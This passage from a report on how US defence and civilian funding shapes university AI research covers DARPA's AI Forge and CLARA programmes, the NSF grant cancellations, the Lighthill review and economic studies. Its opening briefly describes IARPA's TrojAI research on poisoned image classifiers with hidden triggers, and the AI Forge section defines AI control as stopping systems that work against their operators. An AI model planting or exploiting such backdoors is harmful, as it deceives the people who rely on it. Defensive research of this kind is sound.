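Some of the XAI research was also useful for security. IARPA's TrojAI programme looks for poisoned classifiers, programs secretly trained to give a wrong answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a coloured patch. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool that lets a person search for possible triggers. Turek reports that in September 2020 a person with this tool did better than automated detectors alone. The researchers also found that exploiting a poisoned classifier does not require knowing the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could do it.

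Reliability and security are now central to DARPA's plans for universities. In June 2026 it asked universities about their ability to contribute to AI Forge, a programme on interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control, and robustness against attack. The White House had named all three in its AI Action Plan the year before. DARPA defined the detailed challenges at a workshop with eight leading AI companies. It says it wants to complement commercial research rather than duplicate it, by funding foundational work that national security needs (DARPA (2026)).

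AI safety researchers may recognise these topics, and someone posted the request on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write. But the same terms can refer to different work. AI safety researchers often use "control" to mean ways of stopping an AI system from causing harm even if it is working against its operators. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* gives the aim of the control research as "ensuring reliable performance", which could include much ordinary engineering and leaves researchers plenty of room to relabel existing work.

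The terms favour laboratories that already work on these subjects. Projects will last up to a year and receive between $750,000 and $3 million, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). Each university had to send a single response, so CU Boulder asked its researchers to summarise their past achievements in at most 250 words (*NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, 2026). A professor who wanted to move into interpretability from another subject would have had few relevant achievements to list.

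DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of urgent national demand (DARPA's *AI Forge*). The responses show at least that universities want to be eligible for the money. In August 2026 the programme's forum had 129 participating institutions and no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

NSF developed the programme jointly with DARPA. NSF's *AI Forge* gives the goal as AI that is more reliable, understandable to its operators, and "secure in contested environments". Here NSF, the main civilian funder, is supporting the subjects DARPA wants studied instead of offsetting DARPA's preferences.

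The armed services have asked for similar research. The Navy's MURI topic on large generative models shares some of AI Forge's aims but gives a team five years to pursue them.

### Proofs instead of user studies

DARPA is also funding a different approach to reliability. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) told applicants that industry builds large AI systems mainly from machine learning and can offer only weak assurance that they will behave correctly. He wants to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit logical rules and can prove each one.

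CLARA is basic research, but Grosof named military uses for it, including wargames, logistics and the "kill web", a network of systems for finding and attacking targets. He said engineers could, for example, give such a system a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. He also listed uses in medicine and finance.

One technical obstacle is that reasoning about uncertain facts can take far too long. Suppose a system must handle 600 statements, each either true or false. In the general case it needs a probability for every combination, and there are 2<sup>600</sup> combinations, a number with 181 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 61,440 probabilities. Much of CLARA's research is about finding structure of this kind, so that computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

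Teams must also build systems that are fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing ones. The systems must combine at least two kinds of AI in the first phase and three in the second. Each step of an explanation may break down into no more than about ten parts. The programme lasts two years.

The XAI programme judged explainability by whether explanations helped people, whereas CLARA requires an explanation to follow from a logical proof with a suitable structure. A laboratory that had hired psychologists for XAI would have little use for them in CLARA. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) includes a reply to an applicant stating that most teams would not need to plan for ethical review of experiments on people.

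CLARA also shows how much can depend on the programme manager. Grosof has worked on logical rules for years, and his slides cite several of his own publications, including one on a 2015 pilot that checked compliance with a banking regulation. A manager with a background in statistics might have approached the same problem differently, and different professors would have applied.

### Mathematics and autonomy

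In April 2026 DARPA issued *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)*, a call for mathematical research on how AI agents communicate. Officials listed impressive results from companies and laboratories whose AI agents write code and do scientific work, but objected that the methods rested on trial and error and lacked "a rigorous mathematical foundation".

DARPA suggests treating each agent as a mathematical operator that takes an input, changes its internal state and produces an output. Mathematicians know a lot about combining operators and might use this to predict which agents will work well together. In one of DARPA's examples, a system would analyse data from many reactions between acids and bases, separate what they have in common from the details of each experiment, and rediscover the general principle. First-phase awards are worth up to $2 million over 16 months. The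 call mentions military strategy as a possible use but excludes work on particular products, so a mathematician could probably take part without changing much in their research beyond the examples.

Other plans are much closer to combat. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) announced a forthcoming programme on decentralised AI for conflicts that move at machine speed. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA's next aim is combat beyond that range.

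Researchers whose ideas fit none of these programmes can apply through a general call. DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025) began accepting short abstracts in November 2025 on topics including AI and cyber security. But G2Xchange reported that DARPA paused submissions on 9 June 2026, initially for about two weeks, and then extended the pause. DARPA has also issued a general call under the name of Licklider's old office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, according to Granted AI's *DARPA IPTO Office-Wide BAA*.

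### Which topics need defence money?

Defence money changes an agenda least where companies would pay for the same research. The topics in the recent calls differ a lot in this respect:

| Topic | Would companies pay for it? | What defence money probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Yes, for their own products | University research on military and intelligence problems |
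| Communication between AI agents | Yes, for working systems | Mathematical theory |
| Machine learning combined with logical proof | Less, according to Grosof | A large share of the demand |
| Air combat and autonomy in war | Mainly to sell to the military | Nearly all of the demand |

Public money is still useful for research that interests companies, because a company can keep its results secret and has little reason to study a weakness that affects only its rivals. DARPA also hopes that AI Forge will persuade companies to invest in these subjects themselves. If it does, the programme's largest effect will be outside the universities it funds, and counting DARPA-funded papers will not measure it.

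The combination of learning and logic is probably the best example of an academic topic that defence money has helped to sustain. In 2010, when most AI researchers were losing interest in symbolic methods, DARPA asked for a camera that could reason about what it saw. It called for such combinations again in 2022, and later through CLARA. Grosof has an obvious interest in saying that industry neglects the subject, though banks or hospitals might pay for systems that can prove their answers. The topic also does not depend entirely on DARPA. DeepProbLog, a program that trains neural networks together with logical rules and one of the main examples in his presentation, came from the Belgian university KU Leuven.

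## What happens to a subject when the state withdraws its money?

If researchers carry on with a subject after a sponsor stops paying for it, the sponsor probably wasn't the reason they chose it. Withdrawals therefore help show whether sponsors steer research. But sponsors tend to abandon subjects that are already in trouble, as AI was in Britain in the 1970s, so the loss of money may not explain everything that happens next. The American cuts since 2025 are a different test, because officials mostly cancelled grants for their subject matter and did not accuse the researchers of poor work.

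### Lighthill's review

The Science Research Council, a civilian body, was the main sponsor of British university science. By the early 1970s it was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. The two main groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers, and the council worried that the field was not delivering what it promised, as Bushell recounts in *Brain boxes* (2025). The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids and claimed no previous knowledge of AI, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

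In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) reconstructed the review from Lighthill's private papers. Lighthill charged the council for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. He finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey the next year, with comments from four scientists, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill thought two parts of AI had clear aims. One was advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting, and the other was using computers to test theories of the brain and mind. Both had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He criticized much more harshly what he called building robots, a label that also covered programs that played games or stacked simulated blocks. Researchers justified this work as a bridge between automation and brain science. Lighthill found its results so discouraging that he doubted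 whether AI was a single field.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A robot that can choose among ten actions at every step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans, so a computer ten times as fast would let it search only one step further ahead. He concluded that programs succeeded only when people had given them a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem, which undermined the hope of general methods. He also called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", and thought the outlook for machine translation had not improved since the ALPAC report.

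The review was less independent than it looked. Agar shows that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, and that throughout his career Lighthill had believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. A few years later, George Heilmeier applied a similar standard to AI research at DARPA. The British council had no military mission, so military sponsors are not the only ones that demand practical results.

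### What survived at Edinburgh

Edinburgh had the most to lose. By 1973 its robot Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Donald Michie, who led this work, replied to Lighthill with a passionate defence and a request for better computers. In 1974 a university committee recommended keeping AI research but reorganising it. The main lines of work then fared very differently, according to Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, who ran the new AI department from 1977:

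| Work at Edinburgh | After the report |
|---|---|
| Michie's intelligent robots | The university moved Michie to a separate unit; robotics became a main area of growth again after 1983 |
| Christopher Longuet-Higgins's computer models of the mind | He took the work to Sussex in 1974, under the name "cognitive science" |
| Automated reasoning | It stayed and became one of the department's main subjects |

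Longuet-Higgins changed what he called his work more than he changed the work itself. He had always seen AI as a tool for understanding the brain, and he coined the term "cognitive science" in his published reply to Lighthill, whom he largely supported. He also held a Royal Society professorship from 1968 until he retired, so he could change universities without depending on the council for his post.

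It is harder to explain why automated reasoning survived by Lighthill's opinions, since he had listed theorem proving among the disappointments. It probably helped that research on logic needs less equipment than research on robots. During these lean years, David Warren designed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It strongly influenced the Japanese computing project that later helped DARPA win money for Strategic Computing.

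By 1979 the department had only four academic staff (Williams, 2024). In 1983 the British government launched the Alvey Programme, which paid for joint projects between companies and universities, and the department grew to 15 academics. Robotics was one of four areas in which it expanded. This is fairly good evidence that Edinburgh had done less robotics because it lacked money, rather than because its researchers had accepted Lighthill's argument. However, the new projects had industrial partners and included work on assembly and unmanned vehicles, so robotics came back in a more practical form.

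#### How much did the report cause?

The introduction to an online edition of the *Lighthill Report* blames the report for a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade, and Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. But Edinburgh's troubles had started earlier. Its founders disagreed about what AI was for and competed for computer time. One of them, the psychologist Richard Gregory, left in 1970. Howe says the council commissioned the report after it heard about the quarrels.

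In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the atmosphere after his report had let Edinburgh rearrange its AI research successfully while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own record, but the letter fits the other evidence that the dispute was partly about Michie.

The council already had doubts and had steered its reviewer, so it would probably have cut back even without his report. The report gave it a respectable reason and made the cuts harder to reverse. In October 1982, even Roger Needham, one of the scientists who had endorsed the report, joined a colleague in recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

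### NSF's cancelled grants

On 18 April 2025, NSF announced new priorities and cancelled grants for research already under way. The cancelled grants included work on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation, according to NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025). NSF said it had to spend taxpayers' money efficiently and in line with the policies of Congress, the administration and NSF's director. It refused to hear appeals because it had not accused the researchers of breaking any rules.

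The NSF's first round of cancellations covered about 430 grants worth $328 million, an average of roughly $760,000 each, according to ThreatBeat's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, citing Nextgov/FCW. Some grants were for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. Nearly two dozen were for disinformation research, election security, protecting computer-controlled machinery, or cybersecurity scholarships.

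*NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025), from the American Educational Research Association, reports that NSF had terminated more than 1,700 grants by 21 May. About 800 came from its education directorate and nearly 300 from its social science directorate, which leaves roughly 600 for computing and all the other sciences. Nearly 200 of the 1,700 were at Harvard, where the government was cancelling grants across the university, so those are weak evidence of which topics it disliked. Most AI researchers with NSF money kept it, but the cuts fell on a few subjects within AI, where they could remove a laboratory's main source of support.

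#### What the new rules did to research on language and bias

NSF said it would not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. Because the rule depends on a project's purpose, it might treat two laboratories differently even if they train the same program on the same posts to recognise false claims. A project to help a website label those claims is at risk, while one to measure how often such programs flag lawful opinions is probably safe.

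The rules on diversity are less clear for AI. NSF said that projects whose impact was limited to particular groups did not fit its priorities, but it allowed research on such groups when the group was intrinsic to the scientific question, giving the example of technology to assist people with disabilities. A study of whether face recognition works equally well for women and men might qualify, but an applicant could not be sure.

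Suppose our professor wants to know why a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In 1994 Calvin Olano of the Defense Department asked for this kind of research to understand the systems better. The professor could run the same experiments and call the project a study of fairness or of reliability, but since April 2025 reliability has been the safer word. NSF told applicants that it had no list of words to avoid, but its leaders had told staff to screen all new proposals for topics outside the agency's priorities (Education Week, 2025). Changing only the title relabels the project, but if the professor also drops the comparison by race or sex, the rule has changed the research.

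Some subjects have another possible sponsor. DARPA has funded deepfake detection as a security problem, so a laboratory that loses its NSF grant could seek defence money, which comes with deadlines and tests. Research on teaching the public to recognise false claims is much harder to justify on military grounds. When a civilian agency withdraws, a defence agency can therefore gain influence even if it changes nothing itself.

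### What the courts restored

Researchers at the University of California sued NSF and other agencies. The main decisions were:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | A district court orders the agencies to restore grants |
| 21 August 2025 | An appeals panel refuses to suspend the order |
| 26 May 2026 | The appeals court upholds protection for grants cancelled over diversity, but reverses it for grants cancelled by unexplained form letters |
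| 16 November 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to hear the government's appeal |

By 30 June 2025 NSF had restored 114 awards at 45 institutions, equal to about 7 per cent of the terminations counted in May. It kept the original end dates, so a team that had stopped work in April had lost about ten weeks. The team could ask for more time but not more money. It could also have lost postdoctoral researchers to other jobs, and restoring the grant would not bring them back. NSF also had to explain what to do if the lead researcher had since left the university.

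The May 2026 reversal removed protection from awards cancelled by form letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). NSF had said it cancelled the 114 awards this way. Awards that also concerned diversity or environmental justice remain protected, but AI grants on misinformation or deepfakes may not be unless they also touched on one of those subjects.

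LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reports that the University of California grants at stake total roughly $1 billion across all subjects. The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place, but that ruling concerns a temporary order, and the refusal does not settle the constitutional question for the rest of the country.

Courts have partly sided with researchers in other cases, but a researcher can win and still not receive the money. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the administration from using a change in its priorities as grounds for ending billions of dollars in grants, according to Gillies's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants* (2026). The next month an appeals court ruled against a mass freeze of climate and infrastructure grants but held that agencies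 can't be forced to pay them out, according to Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026).

### The end of Minerva

In March 2025 the DoD announced that it was ending its social science research, including the Minerva Research Initiative, which had since 2008 paid university researchers to study the social and political causes of conflict. It discontinued 91 studies on subjects such as migration, climate change and social trends, and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. It said it wanted to save money and concentrate on technologies for future battlefields.

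The saving equals about 0.3 per cent of what the DoD spent on university research in fiscal 2024, so the subject of the research probably mattered more to the decision than the cost. The department had also changed its mind about what it needed to know. Minerva was based on the idea that understanding foreign societies helps to prevent or win wars. The programme had already required military relevance, so a social scientist could not meet the new policy by adding a paragraph about it.

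Social scientists who use computer models can regain defence funding more easily than those who don't. A researcher who models the spread of beliefs could now apply to an AI programme and emphasise the model. A colleague who interviews migrants would have to change methods or find a civilian sponsor, when NSF was also cutting social science. Ending Minerva may therefore push some researchers towards AI, although the DoD did not intend this.

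### Political appointees and peer review

The executive order of August 2025 moved political control to an earlier stage. It directs each agency head to appoint a senior official to review funding calls and grants for consistency with the president's priorities. The official must not approve peer reviewers' choices as a matter of routine. The order also directs agencies to spread grants among a wider range of recipients instead of relying on repeat winners, and to write terms that make grants easier to end.

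The White House budget office's proposed rule on ending active grants is still on hold, but agencies do not need it to reject new proposals. NSF was already returning proposals without completing their review if they did not match its priorities, and it could do this even after outside experts had written their reports.

This kind of selection is very hard to see from outside. A cancelled grant appears on a list, but an applicant whose proposal fails may never learn whether a reviewer or an appointee objected. It is also hard to challenge. In the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the University of California researchers had the right to sue partly because they had lost funding they already held. Someone who never received a grant would find it harder to show what they had lost because of the decision.

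The risk of termination can also change researchers' plans. Suppose a four-year grant has a one-in-four chance of ending after two years. On average it still provides three and a half years of funding, which a professor with several grants might accept. But a doctoral student who needs all four years has a one-in-four chance of losing support halfway through a thesis, which is a good reason to choose a topic with more secure funding.

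### When does a priority become a ban?

The government argues that voters elect people to decide how to spend public money. NSF has always had priorities, and nobody has a right to a grant. Military sponsors routinely reject topics, and nobody treated it as censorship when DoD officials excluded deep learning from several funding calls. A health agency may fund research on helping people to stop smoking without funding research on persuading them to start. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech stops the government from considering the viewpoints that academic research promotes.

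The researchers argue that the agencies punished a point of view. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), the district court for the Northern District of California described grants that the government had ended for "researching forbidden topics". Davis Vanguard's *Appeals Court Denies Trump Admin's Request to Block Grant Reinstatement* reports that in August 2025 the appeals panel rejected the argument that the government was simply choosing not to fund certain activities. One plaintiff, Neeta Thakur, had been studying the effects of wildfire smoke with a $1.3 million grant that was ended seven months early. The court found no evidence that the agency had considered what the public would lose if the project was left unfinished.

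In practice, a priority also differs from a ban because it leaves other subjects eligible for funding. If NSF gives extra money to quantum computing, a very good proposal on algorithmic bias can still win one of the remaining grants, but it can't if NSF excludes algorithmic bias altogether. The difference is smaller when money is short, because a low enough priority will never be funded. It also matters less when another sponsor accepts the rejected work, but the August 2025 order applies the president's priorities to both civilian and military agencies, so a researcher turned down by one agency on those grounds can expect the same objection from the next.

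## What do economic studies show about money and the direction of research?

The effect of funding on AI research is hard to isolate historically because when a sponsor changed its terms or withdrew, computers, research fashions and the people involved were usually changing too. Economists try to address this problem by studying researchers whose funding rose or fell for reasons unrelated to their own work. Their best studies cover medical scientists, small firms and whole industries, so the results apply only partly to university AI laboratories.

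### How economists isolate the effect of money

Simply comparing researchers who have grants with those who don't would be misleading, because agencies pick strong researchers and promising subjects that would probably have done well without the grants.

One solution is to compare laboratories that had a sudden change in funding with similar ones that did not. Suppose one laboratory's funding is cut, and its output falls from ten papers a year to seven. Over the same period, output at each of the similar laboratories falls from ten to nine. Economists would attribute two of the three lost papers to the cut, because the other laboratories lost one without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that output would have changed by the same amount at all the laboratories if there had been no cut. Economists can't check this directly, but if the laboratories' output was already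 following different trends before the cut, the assumption is probably wrong.

Targeted calls, in which an agency sets money aside for a topic, offer the most direct way to study a change in research direction. Economists can look at how much money was available, who applied, and how far the topic was from the applicants' earlier work.

Economists can also compare proposals just above and just below the funding cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. If an agency ranks proposals and has money for 20, the 20th and 21st are probably about equally good, so the award is a likely cause of any large difference in what happens next.

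### The price of a new topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US sponsor of medical research, lets scientists propose research on almost any topic that could improve health. It also issues requests for applications, which reserve money for particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics.

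Myers paired every eligible scientist with every request, which gave more than 20 million pairs. For each pair, a program scored how similar the request was to the scientist's earlier papers. Two documents scored highly if both often mentioned the same rare subjects.

The main result is that shifting the direction of a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The estimate in an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), was an extra $1 million a year.

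One standard deviation is not very far, as one of Myers's examples shows. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, while testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. Myers estimates that the virologist would need about four times as much expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue one.

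#### Ten thousand scientists and one call

The decisions to apply show the same reluctance. Of every 10,000 scientists who could answer a typical request, only five or six did. Myers estimated how that number would change with the size of the budget and the closeness of the topic, allowing for the competition each scientist would expect:

| Change in the request | Extra applicants per 10,000 scientists |
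|---|---|
| Budget larger by one standard deviation | about 4 |
| Topic closer to their past work by one standard deviation | about 17 or 18 |

Similarity therefore mattered about 4.3 times as much as money (17.5/4.11). Calculations that measured similarity in other ways gave ratios between about 3 and 6. Most of the response came from scientists whose similarity was already very high. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

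This suggests that a targeted call mainly directs more money to specialists who already work on a topic, while few other researchers switch to it. The sponsor may still think the money well spent, because Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than cover the extra cost.

#### Would AI researchers be cheaper to move?

Changing research topics probably costs less in AI than in biomedicine, at least for equipment. A single instrument in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for a different topic. An AI professor could use the same processors for speech recognition one year and translation the next. A defence sponsor can make the change easier by supplying data and a scoring method, as DARPA did when language researchers moved into its test topics in the early 1990s. But the professor and students would still have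 to learn a new subject.

The choice of topics may also have made the medical scientists seem less willing to change topics than they were. NIH staff told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. If scientists had neglected a topic because they thought it dull or hopeless, part of the fourfold premium would compensate them for working on a bad topic rather than for switching topics.

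The scientists also had a good alternative, which was to ignore every request and enter NIH's much larger open competition, where they could propose what they liked. A professor who can no longer get civilian grants has less reason to insist on four times the money. The money needed to get a researcher to change topics therefore depends on what other sponsors offer, and it probably falls when NSF awards fewer grants.

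Myers's estimate also provides little information about doctoral students, because it measures how far scientists will move from their published work, and a new student hasn't published any. Influencing a student's first topic may cost a sponsor far less than changing an established professor's.

### When federal money falls

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, citing the growth of corporate funding as one reason. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, opens with this cut but uses a much wider set of programmes to measure what happens to researchers after such losses.

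Babina and colleagues linked payroll records for every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017 to patents, publications and tax data. They then found 61 federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 per cent in one year and later recovered. About 1,300 people had depended on one of those programmes for more than half of their grant money. The researchers compared them with 16,700 people who depended on programmes that never had such a fall.

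Temporary cuts are useful for studying the effect of funding because they are less likely to mean that a subject has run out of ideas. Many of the cuts happened because an agency or Congress favoured another programme that year. Babina and colleagues also checked patents and new companies in the same fields outside universities, and saw no change after the cuts. A decline in the technology itself should have affected businesses too.

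The programmes recovered within three years, but researchers' federal funding fell by about 28 per cent and stayed low. This figure covers all federal agencies, so other agencies evidently did not make up the loss. Researchers' total funding fell by only 14 per cent because private money filled part of the gap. Private funding rose by 29 per cent in fields that already had some, although that estimate is statistically weak.

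Applied to the averages for the whole sample, the estimates give the following yearly output for 1,000 people:

| Output | Without a cut | After a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 302 | 255 |
| Basic publications | 85 | 63 |
| Applied publications | 165 | 160 |
| Publications that patents later cite | 43 | 55 |
| Patents | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| People starting high-tech companies | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Both the number of publications and the share that was basic research fell after a cut. Before the cut, 85 of the 250 publications classed as basic or applied were basic (34 per cent), compared with 63 of 223 (28 per cent) afterwards. The small fall in applied publications could easily be due to chance.

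Private sponsors seem to have influenced who benefited from the research. Companies owned more of the new patents, and more than 40 per cent of the company-owned patents belonged to the researcher's own sponsor. The new patents also tended to be less important, as measured by citations from later patents. Companies usually claim broad rights over research they fund, whereas federal grants typically leave researchers free to publish their results or start a business.

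People also left universities after funding cuts. About half of the sample worked at one in a typical year, and a cut made that about 30 per cent less likely.

#### How much of this applies to AI?

The general pattern is plausible for AI, because AI companies are richer and more interested in academic research than companies in most fields. If NSF or DARPA reduced its grants, some professors would turn to companies for funding, and their research might become less open. The shift could be larger than in the study, since companies can hire AI researchers as well as fund them.

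The numbers shouldn't be applied directly to AI research. The publications come from PubMed, a biomedical database that omits most of the conferences where AI researchers publish. The test of whether a paper is basic research depends on clinical vocabulary and would be meaningless for a paper on machine translation. The estimated fall in total publications is also not statistically significant after allowing for shared influences on researchers in the same department or programme, although the falls in basic and highly cited publications remain significant.

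Babina and colleagues compared federal money with private money, but did not separate military from civilian grants. Their results are a reason to think that the type of sponsor matters, but they can't show whether a professor's research would change if the funding came from the DoD instead of NSF, which matters more for the dispute about defence.

### Open topics and specified topics

In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied a defence sponsor, the US Air Force, which gives small firms research money through a federal programme called Small Business Innovation Research. The Air Force traditionally specified what it wanted in great detail. For example, one competition asked for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might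 need.

The two kinds of competition ran side by side with the same review process. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, the scores produced a ranking, and the Air Force funded proposals above a cut-off. Howell and colleagues concentrated on 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before. They followed the firms until early 2023:

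| Later outcome | Average for all firms | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defence contract | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 points |
| Patent | about 11% | +8.9 points |

Winning a conventional award improved none of these outcomes. Its only clear effect was to make a firm more likely to win another award from the same programme, so the awards led some firms to specialise in winning small Air Force grants.

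The freedom to choose a topic probably helped in itself, though open competitions may also have attracted better firms. The firms they attracted were younger and more often from places such as Silicon Valley. But open awards also helped firms that had previously entered conventional competitions, and conventional competitions with vaguer topics had better patent results than those with more specific ones.

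Howell and colleagues had ties to the government. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the purposes of the research. However, they reported that the Air Force's traditional method had achieved very little, a finding unfavorable to the service.

In university funding, the nearest equivalents to the Air Force's open and specified awards are the armed services' single-investigator grants, which are fairly open, and DARPA programmes such as DEFT, which specify the task and the timetable. The Air Force results offer some support for letting professors choose their own topics in DARPA programmes. Open awards helped most in sectors outside defence, where civilians often understood the technology better than the military did, as is also the case in much of AI.

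But small firms and professors want different things. A firm that wins an open award can hope to sell the Air Force a product and can show investors that it has a military customer, while a professor usually hopes for publications and another grant. Howell and colleagues measured contracts, investment and patents, but not whether anyone changed topic. Even in an open competition, firms had to think of something the Air Force might want. Both the winners and the losers in the study had already done this, so comparing them misses any changes firms made to their plans before applying.

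### Does defence research attract company research?

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tests whether companies cut their own research when a government pays for more. If they did, defence money would change who pays for research without adding much to the total. The study uses data on industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, and on individual firms in France.

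A government may put money into an industry because the industry is already booming, in which case company research would have risen anyway. To account for this, Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defence research spending as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects government research funding but should have no other connection to what companies spend on research. Defence budgets are a reasonable choice because they often change with wars and foreign threats rather than an industry's commercial prospects.

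On average, a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own by 5 to 6 per cent, according to Moretti and colleagues. For example, suppose a government spends $100 million on research in an industry where companies spend $200 million. If the government adds $10 million, companies add $10 million to $12 million. Company research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

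This finding and that of Babina and colleagues, who saw private money go up when federal money went down, are about different things, although they seem to conflict. A professor who loses a federal grant may replace it with a grant from a company. Across a whole industry, government research can still produce ideas, trained staff and the prospect of military sales, which give companies reasons to spend more in their own laboratories.

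If the result holds for AI, a defence programme could affect far more research than it pays for. DARPA hopes AI Forge will have this effect. But Moretti and colleagues measured how much research companies did, not which questions they chose, and research in an industry could double without changing its mix of topics. Their estimates are also averages over many industries and come mostly from firms, so they provide little evidence about university research. A large rise in company research might even take staff away from university laboratories.

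### The military's retreat in the 1970s

*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) is the closest of these studies to the question of defence money at universities. It examines what happened after political pressure in the years around the Mansfield Amendment reduced the DoD's funding of university research. This funding had fallen by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and it never fully recovered.

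After the cuts, universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists who had DoD funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Some became more likely to patent, much as researchers did in the study by Babina and colleagues. In the long run, though, the cuts seem to have reduced science-based innovation in related technologies, and America's lead shrank in fields that the DoD had driven.

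These are mainly measures of the volume of research, but they are also relevant to its direction, because the cuts fell most heavily on the physical sciences and engineering, where the DoD had been the most important sponsor. The losses of young scientists and new PhDs are also consistent with the idea that sponsors shape a field by influencing who is trained in it.

AI may have been an exception. According to the National Research Council, AI funding at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell in the years after the amendment. An average for all defence-funded science could therefore greatly overstate the effect on those laboratories. The average might be more accurate for smaller AI groups, which had less protection.

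### What a study of AI would need

None of these five studies measured the effect of defence or NSF money on the topics of AI papers. Economists could adapt Myers's method to measure it by scoring how closely each DARPA call matched the earlier papers of everyone who might have applied, then checking who applied and what they published afterwards. Anderson and colleagues similarly tracked language researchers as they moved between topics, but without data on individual grants they could not compare researchers with DARPA funding to similar researchers without it.

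The hardest part of the study would be getting the unsuccessful proposals. Myers had NIH's records of these, whereas public announcements such as MURI's give only their number. Ruling out relabelling would also require checking whether researchers had changed their data, their experiments or the people they hired.

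## How do China, Britain and the European Union fund and direct university AI research?

An American professor who dislikes one agency's priorities can usually apply to another. Researchers in China and Europe also have several possible sponsors, but their governments coordinate those sponsors differently. China sets national priorities for AI and expects civilian and military bodies to pursue them together. In Britain, a minister wrote to the national AI institute to push it towards defence. The European Union has kept its main research programme civilian for decades and is now negotiating a change.

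### China's plans and its science foundation

Investigator-led research at Chinese universities depends heavily on the National Natural Science Foundation, which the government set up in 1986, partly on the model of the American NSF. The foundation awards more than 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) a year across all fields. The science ministry has run programmes that direct research more closely, including a national AI project that it opened to applicants in 2018, and provinces and cities pay for laboratories. The armed forces and the state-owned defence companies also buy research from universities. Much of that spending is secret, so outsiders can't calculate a defence share to compare with the DoD's.

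In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan listed eight areas of basic theory to support, including swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and advanced machine learning. The state was largely following the field, since researchers in China and abroad were already working on these subjects and the program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before.

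The plan probably had more effect on how many people study AI than on which AI problems they study. The education ministry approved AI degrees at 35 universities in 2019 and at about 180 more the next year. Some of these were presumably renamed computing courses, and students and employers also wanted AI degrees. But a university that opens an AI department has to hire AI professors, who need research topics and doctoral students for decades.

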